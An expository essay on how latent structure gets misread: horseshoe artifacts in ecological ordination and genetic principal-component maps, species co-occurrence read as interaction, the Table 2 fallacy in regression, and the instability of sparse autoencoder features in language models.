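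| Site | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (driest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.08 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.84 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.54 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.84 |
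| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.39 |
| 7 (wettest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.21 |

Moisture explains everything in this table, but the second component still accounts for 30% of the variance, compared with 47% for the first. The second component separates the middle of the gradient from both ends. If site 4 were next to a footpath, an ecologist might name the second axis "trampling". On a plot of the two components, the sites form a horseshoe whose ends bend inward, so the first component wrongly places site 2 beyond site 1 and site 6 beyond site 7.

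The horseshoe appears because the table contains no information about long distances. Site 1 shares no species with site 4 or site 7, so both are equally different from it. On a straight line, site 7 would be twice as far from site 1 as site 4 is. The sites therefore lie on a curve in the nine-dimensional space of species, and showing that curve takes at least two axes.

### Why the components are waves

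The same thing happens whenever the similarity of two sites depends only on how far apart they are on the gradient. Let w(d) be the similarity of sites a distance d apart, with w(d) = w(−d). Leaving aside the ends of the gradient and the subtraction of averages, the scores f(x) on a component must satisfy

Σ w(d) f(x + d) = λ f(x)

where the sum is over all distances d in both directions. Adding up the scores around each site, weighted by similarity, must give back the same scores multiplied by a constant λ, which measures how much variance the component accounts for. A wave does this:

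Σ w(d) sin(a(x + d)) = sin(ax) × Σ w(d) cos(ad)

The terms containing sin(ad) have dropped out because those for d and −d cancel. Cosines work the same way. When similarity fades gradually with distance, long waves have the largest λ, so they come first. The first component is roughly half a wave, rising from one end of the gradient to the other, and the second is roughly a full wave, high at both ends and low in the middle. If θ runs from −90° to 90° along the gradient, the idealized components are sin θ and −cos 2θ. Since −cos 2θ = 2 sin²θ − 1, the second is a quadratic function of the first, and plotting the second against the first gives a parabola.

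Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out a case that includes the ends of the gradient. For a gradient of length 1 and a similarity of e^(−d), where d is now the absolute distance, the components are approximately sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)). The sine peaks just before the end of the gradient and then turns back, as the first component does in the table. Two sites near an end can therefore have the same first score but different second scores, so the second component is not exactly a quadratic function of the first.

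Diaconis and colleagues applied this to the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005. The first axis separated the parties, and in a three-dimensional plot of the first three axes each party formed its own horseshoe. A single left-right ordering within each party is enough to produce this shape, so the bends are not evidence of a further political dimension. The order along the curves mostly agreed with an advocacy group's ratings of how liberal each member was, but it reflects who votes with whom, which is related to ideology but distinct from it. For example, two Republicans, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, each took the liberal side on 3 of the group's 20 chosen votes, with no vote in common, and ranked 248th and 373rd on the curve.

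A horseshoe doesn't prove that there is only one gradient. Podani and Miklós (2002), in *Resemblance coefficients and the horseshoe effect in principal coordinates analysis*, found that a long gradient along which each species' abundance has a single peak always produces a horseshoe or arch, but that curved arrangements can have other causes.

### Detrending and its critics

By the 1970s ecologists had correspondence analysis, a method better suited to species with peaks. It starts with arbitrary site scores and gives each species the average score of the sites where it grows. It then gives each site the average score of its species, rescales the scores, and repeats these steps until the scores stop changing. For the seven sites above, the scores on the first axis are −1.40, −1.08, −0.61, 0, 0.61, 1.08 and 1.40. The order is now correct, although the sites at the ends are too close together.

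The second axis is still an arch, with scores of 1.35, 0.18, −0.85, −1.37, −0.85, 0.18 and 1.35. The second axis must be uncorrelated with the first, but it can still depend on the first. Ter Braak and Prentice explain that folding the first axis in the middle gives an axis that is uncorrelated with it and still separates many of the species. A real second gradient will appear on the second axis only if it separates the species better than the folded axis does.

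In 1980 Mark Hill and Hugh Gauch proposed detrended correspondence analysis, which removes the arch by dividing the first axis into segments and subtracting the average second-axis score within each segment. It also stretches the first axis where sites are crowded. The method became very popular. Seven years later, Wartenberg, Ferson and Rohlf argued that it was "no better and perhaps worse" than the older methods. They recommended leaving the arch in place and plotting it in two dimensions, even though it represents a single gradient.

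Detrending assumes that any second gradient has the same average at every point along the first. Suppose cattle graze most heavily on moderately moist ground, and grazing changes which plants grow there. The effect of grazing would be largest in the middle of the moisture gradient, and detrending would remove much of it along with the arch. An ecologist cannot tell from the species table how much of an arch is due to grazing. The ecologist Evelyn Pielou, whom ter Braak and Prentice quote, warned of the "unwitting destruction of ecologically meaningful information".

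Tests on simulated data with known gradients gave mixed results. In one of ter Braak's simulations, detrending recovered two gradients much better than plain correspondence analysis did. But the simulated sites were spread evenly over a rectangle, so the assumption about averages was true by construction. Peter Minchin tested the methods on several kinds of simulated vegetation in *An evaluation of the relative robustness of techniques for ecological ordination* (1987). Principal components failed because of the curvature, and detrending sometimes flattened one of the real gradients.

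Ter Braak and Prentice suggested a milder correction that makes the second axis uncorrelated with the square, cube and fourth power of the first. This removes only the curves that theory predicts, but it would also remove the grazing effect if that effect were quadratic. Palmer finds the results sometimes unsatisfactory and prefers detrending by segments. Peet, Knox and colleagues (1988) defended detrending in *Putting things in order*. By 2006, however, most ecologists in the dispute preferred nonmetric multidimensional scaling, according to *Reevaluating the Utility of Detrended Correspondence Analysis and Non-Metric Multidimensional Scaling* (Holland and Patzkowsky, 2006). Nonmetric scaling uses only the rank order of the differences between sites. It can put the seven sites on a straight line if equally different pairs are allowed to lie at different distances.

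### Axes built from measured variables

Measurements of the environment are a better check on an axis's name. Ter Braak and Prentice describe a study of diatoms, which are microscopic algae, in 16 Dutch moorland pools sampled in the 1920s and again in 1978. An acid-loving species increased strongly along the first principal component, and the component correlated strongly with the sulfate concentration of the 1978 samples. The researchers could therefore use evidence from outside the species table to attribute the component to acidification. But such a correlation can also mislead, because a variable that happens to be high at both ends of the main gradient will correlate with an arch even if it affects no plants.

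Constrained ordination uses the measurements from the start. Canonical correspondence analysis, which ter Braak introduced in 1986, regresses the site scores on the measured variables in each round of averaging and replaces those scores with the fitted values, so every axis is a weighted sum of the variables. If moisture is the only variable, there can be only one constrained axis and no arch. The constraint weakens as the analyst adds variables, and it disappears when the number of variables reaches one less than the number of sites.

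Ter Braak and Prentice recommend dropping unnecessary variables if an arch appears, starting with those most correlated with the arched axis. In the grazing example, this advice could lead an ecologist to drop a real cause. Palmer adds that the method may miss the true gradient if nobody measured it, and that observational data can't establish causation.

Ecologists test a constrained axis by shuffling the environmental records among the sites many times and checking whether the real records explain the species better than the shuffled ones. This works if the sites are independent, but neighboring sites usually have similar plants and soils. Shuffling destroys the similarity between neighbors' environmental records as well as any link between those records and the plants, so an irrelevant variable that changes smoothly across the landscape can look significant.

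### Maps of human genes

Geneticists drew historical conclusions from the same waves. From the late 1970s, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues calculated principal components of gene frequencies in many human populations and plotted each component on a map. In Europe, the first component was a gradient running northwest from the Near East. They interpreted it as a trace of the spread of early farmers and linked other components to other migrations.

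In 2008 John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that such maps can arise without any large migration. They simulated populations that exchanged migrants only with their neighbors, at a constant rate, so that genetic similarity declined with distance. The first components formed gradients in perpendicular directions, and later ones formed saddles and mounds, much like the published maps. These shapes are the two-dimensional versions of the half wave and the full wave. They concluded that the maps were not good evidence for particular migrations, though those migrations might still have happened. DNA from ancient skeletons has since shown that farmers did move into Europe from Anatolia.

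McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, showed more generally that the positions of genomes on the components depend only on the average time since each pair of genomes last had a common ancestor. Two histories that imply the same average times therefore give the same plot, even if one involves a migration and the other doesn't. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation in Population Genetic Data*, built the decline of similarity with distance into the statistical model to remove its effects. As with detrending, a real migration that left a smooth gradient would be hard to separate from what this correction removes.

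### Smooth recordings from brains and networks

Time can play the same role as a moisture gradient. In a space with very many dimensions, a random walk takes steps that are each independent of the last. If time t runs from 0 to 1, the first two principal components of a long walk approach cos(πt) and cos(2πt), and they account for about 61% and 15% of the variance. Plotting one against the other gives a smooth parabola, although the walk has no preferred direction. Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published this result in 2018 and pointed out that plots of a neural network's weights during training look similar. In 2023 Maxwell Shinn showed that smooth recordings of brain activity can have wave-shaped components, which Shinn called "phantom oscillations", even if nothing in the brain oscillates.

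One precaution is to run the same analysis on equally smooth random data, much as interpretability researchers compare a trained network with a random one. If the random data give the same waves, the waves are not evidence of anything more specific than smoothness.

The activations of a language model could produce a horseshoe too. Suppose its activations for two years between 1900 and 1999 are more similar the closer the years are. The second component would then separate the middle of the century from both ends, and a researcher might label it "mid-century". This wouldn't show that the network represents a second quantity besides the year, although the curve would be a real property of the activations and later layers might use it. Changing the second component while holding the first fixed would usually produce activations that don't correspond to any year, just as no site in the table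 combines the first score of site 4 with the second score of site 1.

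## Species associations read as ecological interactions

Ecologists also use tables of sites and species to look for interactions between species. If two bird species never live on the same island, one may be keeping the other out, and if two plant species often grow together, one may be sheltering the other. Both patterns can have other causes, and ecologists have argued since the 1970s about how to rule these out.

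### Checkerboard islands

In 1975 the ecologist Jared Diamond described pairs of similar bird species in the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea, that never shared an island, even though the islands occupied by one species were mixed in with those occupied by the other. He compared this pattern to a checkerboard and took it as evidence that the birds compete.

Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied in 1979 by asking how often chance would produce such pairs. Suppose an archipelago has 20 islands and 50 species, and each species settles on 4 islands at random. Any two species have a 38% chance of sharing no island, so about 460 of the 1,225 pairs would never occur together even without competition.

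To answer the question for real birds, Connor and Simberloff used a null model, a procedure that generates data in which the process of interest plays no part. A computer repeatedly shuffles the presence table but preserves some of its features, and the ecologist checks whether the real table is unusual among the shuffled ones. They preserved the number of islands on which each species lives and the number of species on each island. The basic step exchanges the islands of two species:

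| | Island 1, before | Island 2, before | Island 1, after | Island 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Species B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The shuffle keeps the row and column totals the same. Large islands have more species of most kinds, so if the shuffle ignored the island totals, two species that both need large islands would seem to attract each other.

Diamond and Michael Gilpin objected in 1982 that these totals may already reflect competition. Suppose two competitors divide ten islands equally, with exactly one on each. If we place each species on five islands at random, they are completely separate in only 1 of 252 arrangements, so the observed separation is good evidence against chance. But if we also require each island to keep its total of one species, they are separate in every arrangement, and the test can't detect even the most extreme checkerboard. One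 pair matters less in a table with many other species, but a whole group of competitors that limited the number of species per island would still affect the totals.

Diamond and Gilpin also complained that Connor and Simberloff had diluted the evidence by including pairs of species that nobody expected to compete, such as a pigeon and a kingfisher. Ecologists now usually look only at pairs that belong to the same genus or feed in similar ways. *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions* (Connor, Collins and Simberloff, 2013) adopted this restriction when it re-examined the birds of the Bismarcks, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

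Connor and colleagues also accounted for geography, which the presence table omits. Two species at opposite ends of an archipelago could fail to share an island because of barriers to travel rather than competition. They therefore counted a pair as a true checkerboard only if the two species shared no island, occurred in at least one of the same island groups (where ecologists had defined such groups), and had ranges that overlapped more than expected by chance. They found few if any true checkerboards that competition could have influenced. Related species also departed from chance about as much as unrelated ones did, which would be surprising if competition between similar birds were the main cause.

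Diamond, Stuart Pimm and James Sanderson replied that the analysis should have covered each species' whole range instead of one archipelago at a time. They pointed to a map of two cuckoo-doves whose distributions, in their view, clearly required an explanation involving competition. Connor, Collins and Simberloff answered in *The Checkered History of Checkerboard Distributions* (2015) that looking at a map was not a test. The doves met the first two conditions but failed the third, because their ranges didn't overlap significantly more than chance predicted. The doves could still be competing, since competitors whose ranges overlap exactly as much as chance predicts would also fail the third condition.

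Competition may rarely produce lasting checkerboards. When ecologists kept two competing species of flour beetle in pairs of connected patches, checkerboards did not persist. In a mathematical model of the same situation, checkerboards persisted only if the beetles rarely moved between patches, reproduced slowly and competed strongly.

### Joint species distribution models

Shuffling treats all sites with the same number of species alike, even if one is a swamp and another a dune. Ecologists therefore turned to joint species distribution models, which combine a regression for each species with a factor model for what the regressions leave unexplained. In a common version, species j is present at site i if zᵢⱼ is above zero, where

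zᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼxᵢ + λⱼ₁ηᵢ₁ + … + λⱼₘηᵢₘ + εᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is a measured property of the site, such as temperature, and βⱼ is the species' response to it. The η's are the site's values on m latent factors, the λ's are the species' loadings, and εᵢⱼ is independent noise. The factors and the noise are normally distributed with variance 1.

Two species that load on the same factors will occur together more or less often than their responses to temperature predict. Their residual correlation is

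ρⱼₗ = Σₖ λⱼₖλₗₖ / √((1 + Σₖ λⱼₖ²)(1 + Σₖ λₗₖ²))

The factors keep the model manageable, because 100 species have 4,950 pairwise correlations but only 300 loadings on three factors. As in Thurstone's studies, rotating the factors changes the loadings but not the fit. It also leaves ρ unchanged, so ecologists can report residual correlations without choosing axes or naming the factors. Many have also interpreted a positive residual correlation as a sign that one species helps the other, and a negative one as a sign of competition.

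### Two plants that follow moisture

Suppose that two plants have no effect on each other, and that both grow better in moist soil. An ecologist surveys 300 sites and records their temperature, which is unrelated to moisture and doesn't matter to either plant. Nobody measures moisture. Each plant is present if

moisture + ε > 0

where moisture has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each plant has its own independent noise.

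Each plant then grows at about 150 sites. If they were unrelated, they would share about 75 sites, but on average they share 100. Shuffling each plant among the sites would produce 100 or more shared sites less than once in a million tries. Both plants have a loading of 1 on the joint model's single latent factor, so the residual correlation is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. An ecologist who reads this correlation as mutual help would be wrong, because the factor is moisture, an omitted variable.

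If the second plant preferred dry soil equally strongly, the two would share only about 50 sites, and the residual correlation would be −0.5, which would look like competition.

If the ecologist measured moisture perfectly, the residual correlation would be zero. But suppose the ecologist has a cheap meter whose readings correlate with true moisture at 0.8. The readings account for 64% of the variance in moisture and leave 36% unexplained, so the residual correlation is still 0.36/1.36 = 0.26. The ecologist has controlled for moisture, but moisture could still explain the correlation.

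Real interactions can also fail to show up in the table. If two competitors prefer the same moist ground, their shared preference brings them together while competition drives them apart. These effects can cancel, leaving a residual correlation of zero between species that strongly affect each other.

### Tests on rocky shores

Ecologists have compared such inferences with independent evidence, as LaLonde did for job training. Rocky shores suit this comparison well because ecologists have spent decades removing starfish, mussels and seaweeds from them to see what happens to the remaining species.

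Barner, Coblentz and colleagues (2018), in *Can species interactions and species co-occurrence be reconciled?*, tried nine methods on surveys of one such ecosystem, from traditional checkerboard measures to recent machine-learning methods. The associations from each method matched experimentally established interactions at most 6% of the time, and each method picked out a very different set of species pairs from the same surveys. Changing the size of the survey plots or looking at only one type of interaction did not change the result.

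Freilich, Wieters and colleagues (2018), in *Species co-occurrence networks*, calculated correlations between species across 3,847 survey squares, each 50 centimeters wide, from 49 sites in Chile. They compared these correlations with a network of 4,458 interactions known from earlier experiments, surveys and long observation. The known interactions include feeding, competition for space, and help such as providing a place to live. At a significance level of 10%, 46.9% of them appeared as associations.

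Of the pairs that do not interact, 47.3% also appeared as associations, so a significant association between two species gave practically no information about whether they interacted. If the significance test had been the only source of error, about 10% of the non-interacting pairs would have shown an association. The much higher rate suggests that most of these associations were real but had other causes, such as a shared preference for one part of the shore. A second method, based on the probability that two species occur together, detected 69.2% of the interactions but falsely flagged 71.7% of the non-interacting pairs.

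The correlations detected 77.4% of the positive interactions other than feeding, but only 44.4% of the feeding links. The strongest positive association was between a kelp and a limpet that lives almost exclusively on it. Freilich and colleagues suggest that such relationships are easier to detect because they allow a species to live where it otherwise couldn't. However, common species also produced many more false detections. Among species found in more than about 1,000 squares, 70% to 80% of the non-interacting pairs appeared as associations. The 77.4% figure may therefore partly reflect how common the helpful species are.

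The method did worst on negative interactions other than feeding, which are mostly competition. It detected 46.7% of them, but overwhelmingly as positive associations. An ecologist who inferred the type of interaction from the sign would have concluded that most of the detected competitors help each other.

Some associations between two species probably came from a third. The kelp *Lessonia* and the mussel *Perumytilus purpuratus* compete for space on the lower shore. Of the 64 species significantly associated with both, 55 were positively associated with one and negatively with the other. A snail that shelters among the mussels, for instance, would seem to avoid the kelp even if the kelp had no direct effect on it.

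Analyzing the high, middle and low shore separately is a simple way to control for the environment. Compared with random samples of the same size, it improved the detection of competition and feeding only on the high shore. Freilich and colleagues point out that interactions can restrict species to different heights. For example, predators may eat all the mussels below a certain level, and competitors may push each other up or down the shore. Holding height constant then removes some of the evidence for these interactions, much as fixing the island totals did for the birds.

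The Chilean network is an imperfect benchmark because it includes weak links, such as predators that only occasionally eat a certain prey, and these may not affect where either species lives. This could explain many of the missed interactions, but not why so many species that don't interact were associated.

### The case against inferring interactions

Guillaume Blanchet, Kévin Cazelles and Dominique Gravel argued in a 2020 article that co-occurrence is not evidence of ecological interactions, however advanced the statistics. They drew on probability, sampling, and theories of food webs and coexistence.

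A correlation is the same in both directions, but many interactions are not. Foxes benefit from rabbits but harm them, so no single sign describes the relationship. The sign of the correlation may also depend on the size of the plots surveyed. Across a region, foxes will be found where there are rabbits, but within a single field the foxes may have eaten all the rabbits. *Can co-occurrence networks predict plant-plant interactions in a semi-arid gypsum community?* (2018) found that most associations were negative within patches of vegetation and positive across larger plots.

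According to theories of coexistence, two plants can each halve the other's growth and still both survive at every site. A presence table would not show their competition, because both plants would be recorded everywhere. Counting individuals could help, but it would not distinguish competition from different responses to the soil.

Cazelles also argued in 2016 that the association between two species weakens as they interact with more species. The Chilean data do not support this as a general rule, since the share of a species' interactions that appeared as associations was unrelated to how many interactions it had. The other difficulties with reading associations as interactions don't depend on this claim.

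Blanchet and colleagues' title goes slightly too far if "evidence" means anything that should change our confidence. An association would be evidence of an interaction if ecologists had good reason to think they had measured all the important conditions and that other species were not responsible for it. In simulated microbial communities, co-occurrence networks can recover the known interactions in some cases, but they become hard to interpret when species strongly prefer different habitats. Field ecologists rarely know which of these situations they are in.

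### Good predictions without interactions

Defenders of joint models reply that residual correlations are useful even if they don't reveal interactions. In the moisture example, the second plant grows at half of all sites but at two-thirds of the sites where the first plant grows. Knowing where the first plant grows helps an ecologist predict where the second one does, because the first plant's presence indicates how moist a site is, even though digging up the first plant would have no effect on the second.

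Residual correlations can also help ecologists decide what to measure next. If ten species with high loadings on one factor all have roots adapted to wet ground, the ecologist has good reason to measure soil moisture. The gypsum study recommends using co-occurrence networks to generate hypotheses. Freilich and colleagues consider them useful for studying how whole communities respond to the combined effects of environment and interactions. These uses justify fitting the models, but a conservation agency would still need other evidence to predict what would happen if a species disappeared.

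Models designed to estimate competition can have similar problems. Ecologists fitted one to surveys of annual plants on sand dunes, and it passed the standard statistical checks. But when they removed competitors, the model underpredicted the plants' response by at least 50%. They suggested that competition had already confined each species to the places where it competed best, so the surveys contained few cases of strong competition.

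Schiffer (2026), in *Competition and coexistence*, describes an attempt to explain why surveys suggest weaker competition between species than experiments do. Ignoring environmental differences between sites biased the models but did not explain the gap. Huxley, Bowman and Spasojevic (2026), in *Integrating experimental and observational approaches facilitates scaling species interactions to biodiversity patterns*, use experiments to isolate the effects of interactions and field observations to relate them to diversity.

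### Coefficients of control variables

The β's in a species model are also easy to misread. In 2022 Suchinta Arif and Aaron MacNeil warned ecologists against choosing the regression that predicts best and then treating its coefficients as causal effects. Adding a variable can improve prediction and still distort the estimate of another variable's effect. Dead leaves on the ground predict plant cover well because plants drop them, but controlling for them would hide part of the effect of grazing on plant cover.

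Even a regression that estimates one effect correctly may not estimate the others. Suppose that cattle prefer moist ground, so each unit of moisture raises grazing by one unit, and that plant cover follows the rule

cover = 3 × moisture − 2 × grazing + e

Moisture affects both grazing and cover, so an ecologist who wants the effect of grazing on cover has to control for moisture. The regression then correctly gives −2 for grazing. It gives 3 for moisture, which is the effect of moisture with grazing held constant. An extra unit of moisture would raise cover by only 1 in total, because it also attracts cattle, which reduce cover.

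The moisture coefficient can be wrong even in that narrower sense. Suppose clay soil holds more water and supplies nutrients that increase cover, but nobody recorded soil type. If omitting soil type adds 1 to the moisture coefficient, the regression gives 4, which is neither the total effect of moisture nor its effect with grazing held constant. As long as soil type influences grazing only through moisture, the grazing coefficient is still −2. To estimate the total effect of moisture, the ecologist needs a regression that includes soil type and leaves out grazing.

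Reading every coefficient in one regression as an effect is called the Table 2 fallacy, because medical articles often list all the coefficients in their second table. DAGitty, a program for drawing causal diagrams, has a web page called *The Table 2 Fallacy* that explains it using an example with one variable of interest and one confounder. *Ecology needs a causal overhaul* lists the fallacy among ecologists' common mistakes, along with putting every available variable into an analysis. A joint species model with 100 species and five environmental variables has 500 coefficients that could be misread this way.

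*Predictive models are indeed useful for causal inference* (2025) disputes the sharp division between prediction and causation, and defends comparing predictions with observations as a central part of testing causal hypotheses. This is right when rival hypotheses predict different things. For example, if two plants grow together only because of moisture, removing the first should leave the second unchanged, but if the first shelters the second, the second should decline. Predicting where the plants grow at other undisturbed sites wouldn't distinguish the hypotheses, because both could predict that equally well.

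The new interest in causal methods doesn't always lead ecologists back to such experiments. In *The Desperation of Causal Inference in Ecology*, Lizzie (2025) recalls asking a student whether causal inference involved any experiments, and the student was certain it didn't.

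## Sparse autoencoder features as units of a neural network

Ecologists have to infer the processes behind a survey table, but researchers studying a neural network can look up every weight and rerun the network as often as they like. They still have to decide which parts of the network to explain, and the weights don't determine that choice, because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behavior.

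### Why researchers don't read the weights one by one

Suppose a hidden neuron, one between the network's input and its output, computes h = ReLU(2x − 1) from a single input x, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer multiplies h by an output weight of 3. If we double the neuron's input weight and its bias (the constant −1) and halve its output weight, the neuron computes ReLU(4x − 2), which is 2h, and the next layer still receives 1.5 × 2h = 3h. The same would be true for any positive scaling factor, so an input weight of 2 means little without the output weight.

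Reordering the neurons in a layer also leaves the network's function unchanged, provided that their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. A layer with ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, and the corresponding sets of weights are observationally equivalent.

The two changes alter a neuron's position and scale but not which inputs it responds to, so neurons were the natural units to try first.

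### Why one neuron can have several meanings

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose that a layer has two neurons whose activations can be negative, and that the network has to keep track of three kinds of text. It could use three directions 120 degrees apart:

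| Feature | Neuron a | Neuron b |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Legal language | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When the code feature has a strength of 2, the activations are (−1, 1.73). A later layer can measure each feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activations and that feature's direction. The result is 2 for code and −1 for the other two features, and a ReLU turns each −1 into zero. This works well if only one feature is present. If French and code both appear with a strength of 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and both readings are 0.5 instead of 1.

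*A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* explains that a network can avoid losing performance to such interference if the features are rarely active. But individual neurons are still hard for a researcher to interpret. Neuron a takes part in all three features, so no single label fits it, although each feature has a definite direction.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. It computes

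f = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + d

Here x is the list of activations at one place in the network, and f is the code, a list that gives the strength of each feature. The encoder (E and e) computes the code, and the step σ sets many of its entries to zero. The decoder (D and d) rebuilds the activations as x̂. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training chooses all four sets of numbers to minimize the average of

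‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty for using many features, weighted by λ. The simplest penalty, L1, is the sum of the strengths. Training could shrink this penalty without changing the reconstruction by making every direction longer and every strength smaller, so researchers fix the length of each direction at 1. Another common version, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each input.

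In the example with three features, the code (0, 2, 0) gives the activations (−1, 1.73). The three directions add up to zero, so the code (1, 3, 1) gives the same activations. The L1 penalty is 2 for the first code and 5 for the second, so training favors the first.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on a 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 Small. In the largest, only about 44 features were active on average for each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers often name a feature by showing a language model some texts that activate the feature and some that don't, then asking what the first group has in common.

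### Comparison with the factor model

An SAE looks much like a factor model, but the two differ in ways that matter for interpretation:

| | Factor model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | x = Λξ + ε | x = Df + d + error |
| Number of factors or features | Fewer than the observed variables | Usually more than the dimensions |
| Where the zeros are | In the loadings, under simple structure | In the code for each input |
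| Values for one person or input | Not fully determined | Computed from the activations |

Sparsity serves the same purpose as Thurstone's simple structure and removes much of the rotation indeterminacy. If we rotated the three directions above by 30 degrees, an input now represented with one feature would require two, and the loss would rise. Guttman's index has no counterpart in a trained SAE because the encoder gives every activation exactly one code.

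Two SAEs with the same dictionary might still assign different feature strengths to the same activations. Suppose the directions for French, programming code and legal language sum to zero. If strengths can be negative, French and programming code at 1 each produce the same activations as legal language at −1. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves more generally that, for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the activations just as accurately but uses different features on some inputs. Knowing every direction exactly therefore doesn't guarantee that we know which features are present.

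The number of features is also harder to determine than the number of factors. In the SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained, reconstruction error fell with every doubling of the dictionary, from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, and never leveled off at a size that could be taken as the true number of features.

### Whether the features are complete and indivisible

Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find a unique and complete set of features, none of which could be broken down further. Leask and colleagues call such features canonical units. They tested whether SAE features include everything the network represents and whether they can be broken down.

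To test completeness, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. If an added feature reduces the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller SAE had missed. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had a similar feature, and the reconstruction now counts it twice. In that case they swapped the overlapping features instead of adding new ones.

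Leask and colleagues found that smaller SAEs lacked some of the features in larger ones, so their dictionaries were incomplete and not merely coarser. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.589, compared with 0.293 for the larger one. They could also move gradually from the SAE with 768 features to one with 12,288 by adding and swapping features.

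Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem. A network might represent three colors and three shapes by six directions at right angles. A blue square then needs two features, each with a strength of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A larger SAE can give "blue square" its own direction and represent it by one feature with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. The SAE therefore gets a better score with nine features, one for each combination, than with the six that the network uses.

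To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini, given only the descriptions of the parts, picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

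This is good evidence that many features share parts, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Much of what distinguishes "Einstein" from a German scientist in general may lie in the remaining 45%. The network might also use the Einstein direction as a single unit even though we can describe it as a sum, and decomposing the directions can't test whether it does.

### Different features from different random seeds

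The remaining property is uniqueness. An SAE starts from random weights determined by a random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed.

The order of the features is arbitrary, as with neurons, so they first had to match the features of the two SAEs. They used a standard algorithm that pairs features one to one to maximize the average similarity, and ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. A cosine similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance would produce in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

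By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more seeds were added, and was still about 35% with nine SAEs for Pythia. Larger dictionaries had less overlap, and longer training increased it.

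Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. Its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A sensible label is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same feature, just as a good name for a rotated factor was not evidence that the rotation was right.

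Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on a layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often a feature from one SAE had a close match in the others, comparing only decoder directions. On average, a feature had a match about 75% of the time. This is much higher than the figures above, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller and the encoders didn't have to match.

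About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, but about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. This was true even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity.

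### Unstable features in stable subspaces

Rotation indeterminacy explains at least some of the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features as a group occupied much the same part of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed. The unstable features also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, as measured by effective rank.

To show how this could arise, they generated synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly. Every run also found the plane itself, but the features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Two directions are enough to reach any point in a plane, so having twenty leaves many equally good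 ways to reconstruct the same activations.

In GPT-2, however, the "low-dimensional" region has far more dimensions than a plane. Its effective rank is about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that the mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

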